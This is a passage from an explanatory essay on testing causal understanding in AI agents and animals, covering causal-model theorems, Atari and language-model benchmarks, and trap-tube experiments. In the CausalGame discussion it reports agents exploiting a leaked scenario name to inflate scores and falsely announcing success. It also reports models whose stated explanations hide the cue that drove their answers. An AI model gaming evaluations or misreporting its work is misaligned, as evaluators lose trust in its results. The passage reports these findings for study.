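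The tester also has to choose the coin's new position carefully. An agent that always runs right will pick up any coin on its route. If 40 percent of the new positions were on that route, the agent would succeed in about 40 percent of episodes, which a tester might mistake for a weak ability to find coins. Starting the agent in the middle of the level with the coin on its left would avoid this problem, because the two goals would then require opposite actions.

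### A faster version in 2026

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) returns to rewriting the games, this time so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. Testers can edit the rules directly, including some that HackAtari could not change. For example, HackAtari could not move the ladders in Kangaroo because their positions are not stored in the original game's memory.

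The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games, with three runs each, and tested them on altered versions without further training. Performance fell in most cases, even when the edit simplified the game or only replaced the pictures of the objects. Because PPO dates from 2017, this confirms the earlier result in new software but provides little evidence about newer kinds of agent.

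The paper also reports the average absolute change, which stays well above zero, and cites this as a sign of consistent collapses. But that average also includes gains and chance fluctuations, so the signed changes are better evidence.

Delfosse and colleagues warn that some edits change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder versions.

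Another weakness of these studies is the small number of training runs, which the new software's speed could help address. When Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on Breakout, one of the 30 averaged below 2 points in every test. A study with three runs per algorithm could easily miss such an agent or be badly distorted by it. On one graphics processor, a PPO agent can now complete 100 million steps in under an hour from images, or in under 17 minutes from object descriptions. At that speed, a tester could train 15 agents on a game within a day.

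## When performance under many interventions implies a causal model

An agent can succeed in a few altered environments for many reasons, but success under a large enough set of interventions has far fewer possible explanations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that an agent whose regret stays low across a very large set of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training. Their proof also includes a procedure for reconstructing the model from the agent's choices.

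### The task and its assumptions

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities. The table gives the chance of each value for every combination of the variable's direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, or none, and makes one decision. Its reward depends on that decision and on some of the variables. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

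- Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the graph includes every common cause. The agent need not observe them all.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows which variables exist and how the reward depends on them.
- The agent's decision does not affect any variable that goes on to affect the reward.
- The best policy is not the same for every distribution of the variables.
- The agent can use a different policy for each intervention, as if someone had told it which one took place.
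- Under every intervention in the set, the agent's regret is at most some number δ.

Diagnosing a patient satisfies the third assumption, because naming a disease does not change it. The grass-and-sand maze also satisfies it, because the agent's turn does not move the pill. The switch rooms violate it, because the agent's press opens the door and the open door leads to the reward.

However, the maze does not satisfy the fourth assumption. An agent that can see the pill should always go to it, so one policy is best in every version of the maze. The theorem applies only when the reward depends on something the agent cannot see.

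A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for instance by fixing it, shifting it or swapping 0 and 1. The set of interventions contains all local interventions on every environment variable, all random mixtures of them, and versions of the task that hide some of the agent's observations. It excludes changes to the reward rule.

This set includes cutting a link by letting a coin toss decide whether the door opens, because that mixes "force the door open" with "force it shut". Richens and Everitt leave out interventions that add a link, such as making the door depend on a button, because a person has to know part of the graph to choose one safely. For example, if Y already causes X, making Y depend on X would create a loop.

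The theorem holds for almost all probability tables and reward rules. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the reward fluctuates but never its average.

### What the agent has learned

In this theorem, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policies, taken together, contain enough information to work out the graph and the probability tables for every variable that affects the reward. These variables include ones that matter only because they influence what the agent observes.

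If the agent's regret is zero, the reconstruction is exact. If the regret is small, the largest possible error in each probability grows in proportion to δ. The reconstructed graph then contains no false links, but it can miss links whose effects are about as small as the regret. Richens and Everitt also tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. Even when the agents had fairly high regret, the procedure recovered the graph much more accurately than random guessing would have.

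Conversely, someone with a nearly correct causal model can compute policies with low regret for any reward based on the model's variables. These policies also work under interventions that add causal links, so a model recovered from local interventions is useful for a much wider range of interventions.

This result limits what training on observational data can guarantee. Suppose an agent must predict a label Y from a feature X and is trained only on observed pairs of X and Y. As with the two agents in the corridor, such data generally fit both X → Y and Y → X. No training method can then guarantee low regret under interventions on both variables without further data or extra assumptions.

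### Reconstructing a dependency from guesses

A constructed example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. An agent has to guess a hidden variable X, which is 0 or 1, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Left alone, X is 1 with probability p. The tester forces X to 0 with probability q and tells the agent what q is. The chance that X is 1 is now

(1 − q)p.

The best guess is 1 while (1 − q)p is above 0.5, and 0 once it falls below. The tester raises q from zero and records where the agent changes its guess. The tester can then calculate p without the agent reporting a probability. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.375, then (1 − 0.375)p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

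If p is below 0.5, the agent already guesses 0 when q is zero, so forcing X to 0 never changes its guess. The tester can force X to 1 instead. The general proof likewise always mixes in an intervention that makes some other decision better.

Now suppose a second variable, Z, might cause X. The tester sets Z to 1 and finds the switching point, then sets Z to 0 and finds it again. If the agent switches at 0.375 in the first case and at about 0.167 in the second, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so Z affects X. A common cause of Z and X could not explain the difference, because the tester set Z from outside. To check that the link is direct, the tester would repeat the comparison while holding every other variable fixed.

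The same method works further back in the graph. When the tester leaves Z alone, suppose the agent switches at 0.286, which gives p = 0.7. If r is the chance that Z is 1, then

0.8r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.7,

so r = 0.5. The tester can now set a possible cause of Z, find the new switching point for X and calculate how r has changed. By repeating this step, the proof works backwards from the variables that directly affect the reward to all of their causes.

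### Why one pair can miss the dependency

The table shows the best guess for several values of q. Each row is a possible pair of environments, one with Z set to 1 and the other with Z set to 0.

| q | Chance that X is 1, with Z = 1 | Best guess | Chance that X is 1, with Z = 0 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
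| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

With q = 0, the best guess is 1 in both environments, so an agent that knows exactly how Z affects X behaves the same way as one that has never learned about Z, and both have zero regret. A tester who ran only this pair would miss X's dependence on Z, however many episodes they used. The average rewards would differ (0.8 and 0.6), but only because X is easier to predict in one environment.

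The pair with q = 0.25 does separate the two agents. An agent that knows only that X is normally 1 with probability 0.7 would guess 1 in both environments, while the better-informed agent would change its guess. The best guess differs between the two environments for any q between 0.167 and 0.375, but a tester who picked q at random between 0 and 1 would land in that range only about one time in five.

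The tester can find the switching point by trying a value of q, seeing which guess the agent makes and halving the remaining range each time. If the agent has a single switching point, ten steps locate it to within 0.001. Richens and Everitt's algorithm instead draws many random values of q and estimates the switching point from how often the agent makes each decision.

### How regret blurs the result

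An imperfect agent can switch too early or too late. In the guessing game, a wrong guess lowers expected reward by |2(1 − q)p − 1|, which is small near the true switching point. If the agent always makes a definite guess and its regret never exceeds δ, the tester's estimate of p lies between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.05, a true value of 0.8 could appear as anything from 0.76 to 0.84, and 0.6 as anything from 0.57 to 0.63, so the effect of Z is still easy to see. But an agent that ignores Z and always switches at 0.286 never has a regret above about 0.143. If that is the best bound the tester can establish, the agent may have learned nothing about Z.

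Errors also grow as the tester works backwards. Setting Z changes the probability of X by only 0.2, so a 0.01 error in p becomes a 0.05 error in r, even if the tester knows the effect of Z exactly. Low regret in a task can therefore be good evidence about the immediate causes of the reward but much weaker evidence about what causes them.

### Agents whose actions change the environment

Robots and game-playing agents usually earn reward by changing their surroundings, but the 2024 theorem assumes that an agent's actions do not affect its environment. Richens and Everitt expected that the theorem could be extended, because this assumption mainly simplifies their proof. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it by proving that an agent that can adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the environment's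 causal model even when its actions affect the environment.

The switch rooms illustrate why this is plausible. Suppose the switch opens the door with probability s, the door leads to a reward of 1, and the long route gives a reward of 0.6. The tester forces the door to stay shut with probability q and tells the agent what q is. Using the switch is best while (1 − q)s is above 0.6. An agent that abandons the switch at q = 0.4 acts as if s = 1, while one that abandons it at q = 0.25 acts as if s = 0.8. The value of q at which an agent changes route therefore reveals how reliable it takes the switch to be.

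Ceriscioli and Mohan also give an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from an agent that responds optimally to each intervention. The algorithm can use anything the tester already knows about the graph. They apply it to environments with one agent or several, and identify conditions under which one robust agent reveals enough to work out the others' best policies. They also show how to apply the results to multi-step tasks in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state.

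### Many goals in one environment

An agent might also show what it knows by achieving many different goals in an unchanged environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about such agents. The environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

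The agent's policy then determines the chance P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error of the recovered value P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n = 50 and 0.024 when n = 1,000. Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one would reveal P to within 0.07 at n = 1,000. For rare events, the error can be much larger relative to P. If P = 0.001, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, it could be nearly seven times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

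The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose the agent has to try an action ten times, and can achieve its goal either by getting a certain outcome more than r times or by getting it at most r times. Its actions reveal which of the two it is pursuing. If r is small, a good agent pursues the first. If it switches to the second when r reaches 7, then P, the probability of the outcome on each try, is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More tries would narrow the range.

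Richens and colleagues also prove that good performance does not imply such a model in agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can act perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to produce the desired state, without knowing how likely that state is. For performance to imply a model, at least some of the goals must involve more than one step.

The researchers tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny compared with a robot simulator. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments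 the agent only partly observes.

The model recovered from goals can contain less causal information than the one recovered from interventions. In a room where pulling a lever opens a door and lights a lamp in the same time step, the door's movement might turn on the lamp, or the lamp's circuit might open the door. An agent can achieve any goal in this room without knowing which is true, because the two events always happen together. If the tester disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know whether the door will still open. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

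### Does the agent use the model?

*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, an online essay on the 2024 theorem, objects to the phrase "world model". The proof shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent has a separate component that represents the world or that it consults one when choosing.

In the guessing game, for example, one agent might store the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 and calculate (1 − q)p each time. Another might store only the two switching points, and a third might store a long list of the right guess for each combination of Z and q. All three would make the same choices, so the tester would recover the same model from each. The tester could use that model to calculate the best policy for a game with different rewards, but only the first agent could easily be adapted to play it.

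The essay compares the theorem with a well-known result in decision theory. If a person's choices between gambles obey certain rules, an observer can describe the person as maximising a numerical utility, even if the person has no such number in mind. The reconstructed model also depends on the variables the tester chooses. A tester could question the same doctor about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, and recover two different graphs, neither of which need match the variables the doctor actually thinks in.

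Richens and colleagues accept much of this in the 2025 paper. They say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The theorem does answer one version of the objection, because the recovered probabilities are close to the environment's true ones. By contrast, an observer can attribute beliefs and a utility to an agent that acts at random, but those beliefs need not be true.

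Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out how it stores a model. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. It is a separate question whether an agent understands causes if a causal model can be recovered from its behavior but there is no such internal evidence.

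### Agents that have to discover the change

The essay's other main objection is that the theorem assumes the agent has information that real agents lack. The agent's policy can depend directly on the intervention, but a robot has to detect a change through its sensors.

One of the paper's authors replied that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that keeps its regret low using only its observations would still do so if told about the intervention, because it could ignore the extra information. The theorem therefore covers that agent too.

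The reply is correct, but it only helps if such an agent can exist. In the guessing game, the agent observes nothing, so if nobody tells it q, it is like an agent in the switch rooms without a sign. If it always guesses 1, its regret is 1 when q = 1. An agent can meet the theorem's condition without being told about the interventions only if its observations reveal enough about each one in time to act on it.

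*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent could plan when its observations reveal some of this information. As it acts, the agent updates a joint estimate of the current state and which altered environment it is in. The paper shows that a standard family of exact planning methods still applies when the number of remaining steps is finite. However, the agent starts with a causal model, so the framework doesn't show how an agent could acquire one.

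### The number of interventions

The most serious difficulty for a tester is the size of the set of interventions. Mixtures of local interventions can produce any distribution of the environment's variables, so the theorem assumes that the agent performs well under all of them. Even a finite reconstruction can be large. In an environment with ten binary variables, checking how one responds to every combination of the other nine would require finding 2⁹ = 512 switching points.

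Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their set of changes is large, and they expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to still reveal part of the causal model. The guessing game supports this, since two switching points were enough to show that Z affects X. The 2025 proof also needs far fewer goals than the theorem's statement suggests, because about n well-chosen goals are enough to recover each probability. But neither paper says how much a tester can infer from a few arbitrary changes.

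An agent can do well on a few changes with a model that covers little else. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a hidden variable that is 0 or 1. One action resets the variable with a coin toss, and another holds it fixed. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading. A model that can predict the readings after any sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each further hold adds evidence about the variable. But if the agent's controller always resets after one or two holds, a model with finitely many states can predict everything that happens, and it need not cover a tenth hold in a row.

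The agents in the Atari studies each faced at most a few altered versions of a game. Their failures can show that they lack a causal model accurate enough for those versions, if they had the information they needed. But if they had succeeded, the theorem would not have applied. It implies that an agent without an accurate causal model must do badly under some intervention in the set, but the tester's few interventions may not include that one.

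## What a passed or failed test does and does not show

Passing one paired-environment test supports only the claim that the agent did what the change called for in those two environments, with the information it had. People usually want to conclude more, and how much more they can conclude depends on what else could have produced the same result. A tester can often find this out by running one more pair.

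### Claims in order of strength

The table lists five claims that people make about agents, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour depends on a feature | Changing the feature changes the behaviour, by more than an irrelevant change does |
| The agent behaves correctly in both environments | Regret is low in each |
| It stays correct under unseen changes to the same dependency | Regret is low in versions that played no part in its training |
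| It can learn new dependencies | After exploring, it has low regret in environments whose links it could not have known beforehand |
| It holds and uses a causal model | The tester finds the model inside the agent, and editing it changes the agent's choices as the edited model predicts |

Only the weakest claim holds for Agent A in the grass-and-sand maze, because its turns depend on the floor. Agent B also behaves correctly when the pill moves, but its training included every combination of floor and pill position.

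In the switch rooms, the tester could check how an agent handles changes it didn't see in training by varying how reliable the switch is. Suppose a sign shows the chance that the switch will work, and the agent has trained only with signs showing 100 percent and 0 percent. The tester then uses signs showing 80 percent and 30 percent, while the long route still gives a reward of 0.6. On average, an agent that always takes the long route gets 0.2 less than it could at 80 percent, and one that always uses the switch gets 0.3 less than it could at 30 percent.

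Success on interventions a model has seen can be a poor guide to success on new ones. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave language models the results of interventions on small systems of on/off variables and asked for rules that would reproduce them. The benchmark runs the rules under both the interventions the model saw and withheld ones, and it credits correct behavior however the rules are written. On 250 problems that did not reveal the causal order, GPT-5.4's rules reproduced all the results it had seen 62.8 percent of the time. Only 46.5 percent of those successful rule sets were also correct under every withheld intervention.

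Part of that shortfall comes from the evidence, not the model. A conventional search program found rules that fitted the data exactly in 90 percent of the problems, but only 59.6 percent of those rules were right under every withheld intervention. Several sets of rules could fit the same data, so even a perfect reasoner would sometimes have picked the wrong one. Batzoglou therefore added interventions to 100 of the problems until the searches found no rival rules that still fitted. Models still did worse when they had to work out the causal order themselves.

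A stronger claim in the table does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, an agent that is good at learning new causal links may still fail a test that gives it no chance to explore.

### The trap tube

Researchers who study animals have argued over inferences like these for three decades, often about a single task. In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli tested four monkeys that had already learned to push food out of a tube with a stick. The new tube had a hole with a small trap underneath, so the food came out if the monkey pushed from one end and fell into the trap if it pushed from the other. After 140 trials each, three of the monkeys were still performing at chance.

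The fourth monkey solved the task reliably, but it seems to have done so by putting the stick into whichever end was farther from the food. That rule always works when the trap is in the middle of the tube. When the experimenters moved the trap off centre, so that the rule gave the wrong answer, the monkey succeeded in only 20 percent of trials.

Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, repeated the comparison with chimpanzees. Two solved the original task. With the trap off centre, one made a single mistake, on its first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. Limongelli and colleagues concluded that neither was using a distance rule and that the results favoured an understanding of cause and effect. That conclusion seems too quick, because the chimpanzees could have used the distance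 rule while it worked and dropped it after a mistake or two. As the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out, they could also have followed a rule of pushing food away from the trap, which works wherever the trap is.

Reaux and Povinelli later turned the trap upside down, so that food could no longer fall into it, to find out what a successful chimpanzee had learned. Megan, the only one of their chimpanzees to have solved the task, still pushed from the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials. They concluded that she and the others did not understand how the trap worked.

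This test is flawed because the food came out whichever end Megan used, so her old habit had zero regret. An animal that understood the trap perfectly might have kept the habit because it had no reason to change, or because pushing from the far end moves the food a shorter distance.

Adult humans behave much as Megan did. When other experimenters gave people similar tubes, the people also tended to push from the end farther from the food when either end would have worked. The experimenters then showed 19 adults diagrams of a related task, in which a person pulls one of two rakes to drag food across a table. One side of the table had a hole, placed where the food could not fall into it. In one version 15 of the 19 adults chose the side without the hole, and in another 16 did. Most of them would therefore fail by the standard applied to Megan, even though adults understand that things fall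 into holes.

Chimpanzees tested on the same two tables showed no significant preference for either rake. By that standard, they understood the hole better than people did. But only one of the six had reliably avoided the hole when it did catch food, so the others may have been ignoring it. This makes indifference to a harmless hole as hard to interpret as avoidance.

The test can be fixed by changing it so that the old habit often fails. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* describes a version in which pet dogs tilted the tube by pulling down one side. The food started in the centre, with a working trap on one side and a similar-looking harmless trap on the other. A dog that avoided anything resembling a trap would have no basis for choosing, so it would get the food in about 25 of its 50 trials. The table shows how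 three rules would do in each design.

| Rule | Working trap in the middle | Working trap off centre | Harmless trap | One working trap, one harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push from the end farther from the food | succeeds | fails | succeeds | half the time |
| Move the food away from any trap | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | half the time |
| Move the food away from traps that work | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

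All three rules succeed with the harmless trap alone, so success there cannot tell them apart.

Even in the two-trap version, an animal with 50 trials could learn which shape goes with food without knowing why. One way to test for this is to add a task that works the same way as the tube but looks different, such as the table Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares built in *Tubes, tables and traps*. Great apes solved both the tube and table tasks but showed no sign of transferring what they had learned from one to the other. They may have learned something specific to each apparatus, or they may have known how traps work and failed to see that the two tasks were alike.

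### False passes

A false pass occurs when an agent passes a test without the ability the tester wanted to detect, as the monkey that pushed from the far end did. Each of the usual explanations for a false pass suggests another pair of environments to test.

| Possible explanation of the pass | Further pair |
|---|---|
| The agent trained in both environments | Change the same link in a way that never occurred in training |
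| It memorised an action for each cue | Keep the cue but change something else, so that the cue calls for a different action |
| It used a second shortcut | Change the suspected feature and leave the dependency alone |
| It recalled facts from its training text | Repeat the pair with invented objects and a newly generated causal graph |

If the agent has trained in both switch rooms, the tester could introduce a switch that works only on the second press, with a sign explaining this. An agent that knows only "press once" and "take the long route" will lose reward whichever it chooses.

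To test for a memorised rule, the tester can instead leave the "connected" sign unchanged but visibly cut the reward behind the door from 1 to 0.3. The long route still gives 0.6, so an agent that works out the consequences will now take it, while an agent that presses the switch whenever it sees "connected" will get 0.3 less. If the tester only reworded the sign, a memorising agent might fail because it couldn't read the new wording, so its failure would show less.

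A tester who has just removed an obvious shortcut can easily miss a second one. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a shortcut in its own benchmark. Language-model agents design drones, try out up to 200 of them in small batches, and submit a final design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones. A hidden causal model determines which drones survive. During early runs, the researchers noticed that some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed, and traced this to a field in the interface that contained the scenario's internal name. One name ended in "env_shift", and an agent inferred from it that conditions would change between the trial flights and the final evaluation.

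Agents from 13 models repeated the hidden name in 20 to 62 percent of their final reports, depending on the model. Survival in those trials averaged 18.5 percentage points higher than after the researchers removed the name. This comparison is the further pair the table recommends, because it changes the name but not the drones' physics. GLM-5.1's survival rate was 94 percent with the name and 66 percent without it. The best possible designs should reach only 78 to 85 percent, so the name may not fully explain the higher figure. The benchmark's main results come from the corrected version.

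Recall is mainly a risk with language models, which may recognise a published graph even under new names.

### False failures

A false failure is the reverse, a failed test by an agent that has the ability. Megan's result may be one.

| Possible explanation of the failure | Further pair |
|---|---|
| The altered environment looks unfamiliar | Use the new appearance but keep the old dependency |
| The agent could not find out about the change | Make the same change, with a sign or time to explore |
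| It knew what to do but could not do it | Require the same choice, with an easier action |
| Its old habit cost nothing | Arrange the rewards so that the old habit loses |

The HackAtari experiments pair Breakout with a recoloured version to test the effect of appearance, and agents did badly on the recoloured version although the rules had not changed. Missing information can affect even a careful test. In *ReplaySCM*, the search program's failures on withheld interventions give a count of the problems that could defeat a solver even after it had fitted all the evidence.

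Weak motor skill may have hidden what apes knew about the trap tube. In the original task, they had to use a stick to push the food away from themselves. In *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, Mulcahy and Call describe this as particularly difficult for primates in some situations. They tested five orangutans, two chimpanzees, two bonobos and a gorilla on a modified tube. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, this tube was wider, which allowed other ways of using the stick, and apes did better with it.

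Using a tool may also take up attention that an animal needs for the problem itself. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, apes that moved a reward through a maze with their fingers did better than apes that had to use a tool. The apes with tools never learned to avoid the traps and did about as well as apes that had no information about which traps worked. But apes that had already learned to avoid the traps had no trouble with the tool. The tool seems to have interfered more with learning about the traps than with using what an ape already knew, and a single performance test would not distinguish a failure to learn from a failure to use knowledge.

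Making the action easier can also remove part of the causal problem, an objection Martin-Ordas and colleagues raise to earlier table versions of the task. With the colour-and-mass blocks in CausalWorld, a tester could replace the robot's own shove with a choice between two preset shoves, one for heavy blocks and one for light ones. The robot would still have to work out whether colour indicates mass, but it could no longer fail by shoving badly.

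### Right answers and missing links

An agent can also pass a test without showing how much of the environment's structure it has worked out. In *CausaLab*, agents study one crystal and predict the resonance frequency of another. They must also write a hypothesis that lists every cause-effect link and gives an equation for the frequency.

The table shows results for GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, on six-variable graphs. The edge score is 1 if the model lists every link and adds no false ones. The equation score measures whether the model identifies the right causes of frequency and gives them the right weights.

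| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Edge score | Equation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 90% | 0.469 | 1.000 |
| 20 observations | 92% | 0.471 | 1.000 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.311 | 0.385 |
| 5 observations and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.799 | 0.959 |

With 20 observations, the model made 92 percent of its predictions correctly but had an edge score of only 0.471. Every link it listed was real, and its equation for the frequency was perfect, but it left out links among the other properties and found only 31.6 percent of all links on average. *CausaLab* presents this as a gap between prediction and causal understanding. More specifically, the gap was in links the model didn't need, since all the other properties of the second crystal were visible.

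The model may not have needed causal reasoning to find the equation. The equation has no noise and at most six unknown numbers, a base value and five weights, so 20 records are more than enough to find them by algebra. The instructions were to reason about causes instead of fitting the data, but the correct equation is the same whichever method the model used.

The missing links would matter for a different question. Suppose that each unit of radiation raises a crystal's temperature by 2, and the frequency is

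10 + temperature + radiation.

An agent that knows this equation can predict a crystal's frequency when the temperature and radiation are visible, even if it has missed the link from radiation to temperature. But raising the radiation by 10 raises the temperature by 20 and the frequency by 30, and an agent that had missed the link would expect the frequency to rise by only 10. A tester who cares about that link should therefore score a task that requires it, such as reaching a target frequency with one adjustment to the radiation.

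Adding 20 interventions to the same five observations raised the edge score from 0.469 to 0.799, while accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent. With about 50 episodes per condition, the ten-point fall could easily be chance, but the rise in the edge score is too large to be chance. The model found many more links when it could run experiments, but its predictions were no more accurate.

Showing a model good experiments only partly substitutes for letting it choose them. In a four-variable version, the researchers gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, well-chosen interventions instead of letting it choose its own. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 90 percent, but its edge score fell from 0.793 to 0.728.

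Some failures on the benchmark come from stopping too early. GPT-5-mini left about half its interventions unused, and when it failed, its final hypothesis often contradicted data it had already collected. Telling it to check the hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy from 48 to 60 percent. That is six more correct answers in 50 episodes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

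### Judging an agent's stated reasons

In the row for interventions alone, the model predicted the frequency correctly 82 percent of the time, but its written equation scored only 0.385. It must often have reached the answer by a method it did not write down, perhaps because it had not updated the equation. A tester who judged the model's understanding by its equation would have underestimated it.

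*CausalGame* scores written explanations as well as results. Language-model judges read each agent's report and award up to 16 points, 11 of them for causal reasoning. In some scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help enemies find the drone. Drones that come back therefore tend to have damaged antennas, and an agent might conclude that antennas need more protection. But the best design leaves the antenna unprotected so that storms destroy it early.

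The best of 30 models reached 68.0 percent survival, and only 5 to 7 percent of sessions received credit for causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe survival and understanding as decoupled. In their second main family of scenarios, where a hidden source of interference causes the losses, two sessions reached near-optimal survival, and both scored zero for causal reasoning. In the antenna scenarios, however, the average score on one causal criterion was 0.05 for failed designs and 0.42 for near-optimal ones.

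The reports also had some predictive value. Among sessions whose trial designs had survived 75 to 85 percent of the time, those credited with causal reasoning did 3.0 points better in the final evaluation than in the trials, while the others did 4.5 points worse. We would expect this if the judges were detecting real causal reasoning, because an agent that had identified the mechanism would be less likely to pick a design that had merely been lucky in a small batch.

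The judges are a weak point, though. Three of them agreed well on whether an agent had cited data or reflected on its mistakes, with agreement of 0.85 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on causal reasoning was only 0.61 to 0.64. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of zeros, which lowers the statistic even when judges mostly agree, and they acknowledge that model judges may share biases. Agents can also be wrong about how well they did. In 39 sessions, an agent announced success with a design whose survival fell well below the winning threshold.

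More basically, an explanation can leave out the cause of a choice. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added to multiple-choice questions a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three language models then chose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When models had to explain their answers, their explanations mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases for three of the four models tested, and in 6.4 percent for the fourth.

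These models were fairly small, and they explained their answers afterwards instead of reasoning aloud beforehand. Still, the experimenter had independently measured the effect of a cause, which a reader of explanations usually can't do. Reading only the explanations would almost never have shown that the expert mattered, but comparing answers with and without the sentence would have shown it at once. Testers can use stated reasons to decide which pair to run next, but not as a substitute for running it.

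### Two standards for causal understanding

Even if an agent passes the original pair of environments and every further pair the tester can think of, whether it has causal understanding depends partly on what that term means.

By a behavioural standard, to understand a cause is to respond correctly when someone intervenes on it. We judge people in a similar way. If a mechanic can repair engines that have failed in ways she has never seen, that is enough for us to say she understands engines. The standard also allows for degrees, since one agent may cope with a wider range of changes than another. The theorem about robust agents suggests that an agent can't behave well over a wide enough range of changes without some causal knowledge, because low regret then requires the information in a causal model.

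On a representational standard, an agent understands causes only if it represents how outcomes depend on interventions and uses that representation to choose. Correct responses are only evidence that it does. The main argument for this standard is that different processes can produce the same behaviour in every case tested so far and then differ in the next one. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (a 2011 chapter) explains how this could happen in animals. If natural selection has prepared an animal to notice the visible features that usually accompany useful physical properties, learning about those features could lead it to behave much as it would if it had physical knowledge.

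Povinelli (2020), in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?*, doubts that tests on animals can settle the matter. Twenty years after his book on chimpanzees' grasp of physics, he argues that researchers face intractable conceptual problems that they mostly do not acknowledge. Higher-order thought about objects depends on perceptual representations of the same objects, so a behavioural test that engages one will also engage the other.

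The choice of standard affects how researchers describe a result. Horner and Whiten (2007) gave a trap-tube task to six chimpanzees. Two developed a successful strategy that anticipated the trap, but the researchers found no evidence that these two represented the causal relations involved. Children aged three to four showed a similar limitation, and children aged five to six mastered the task. The two chimpanzees met the behavioural standard for understanding the trap within the range of situations they could handle, but there was not yet evidence that they met the representational standard.

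The two standards agree for most practical purposes, since neither accepts one passed pair as enough. They disagree about an agent that stores only a long list of the right choices, like one of the agents in the guessing game. A defender of the behavioural standard has to say that this agent understands its environment, and a defender of the representational one has to explain why the list isn't a representation, given that someone could reconstruct the causal model from it.

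The best reply is probably that the list is tied to one goal. The tester can check for this by changing what earns reward, telling the agent about the change, and not retraining it. This test is still behavioural, but it checks for the main practical benefit of having a separate causal model.

### What internal evidence could add

Looking inside the agent could help the tester choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In the switch rooms, the tester might search a network's activity for a pattern that indicates whether the switch is connected. Finding one would be weak evidence, because the sign is in view and the network's activity may reflect it even if the network does not use that information. Eftekharizadeh separates several findings that researchers often treat as the same. A variable can be readable from a network's activity, parts of the network can be important to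 its output, and changing those parts can change the output, even if the network does not use that variable.

The stronger test is to edit the pattern. While the sign still reads "connected", the tester would change the agent's internal activity to the pattern for "disconnected" and see whether the agent takes the long route. If the pattern is part of a causal model, the edit should also change related choices, such as whether the agent walks to the door, but not unrelated ones.

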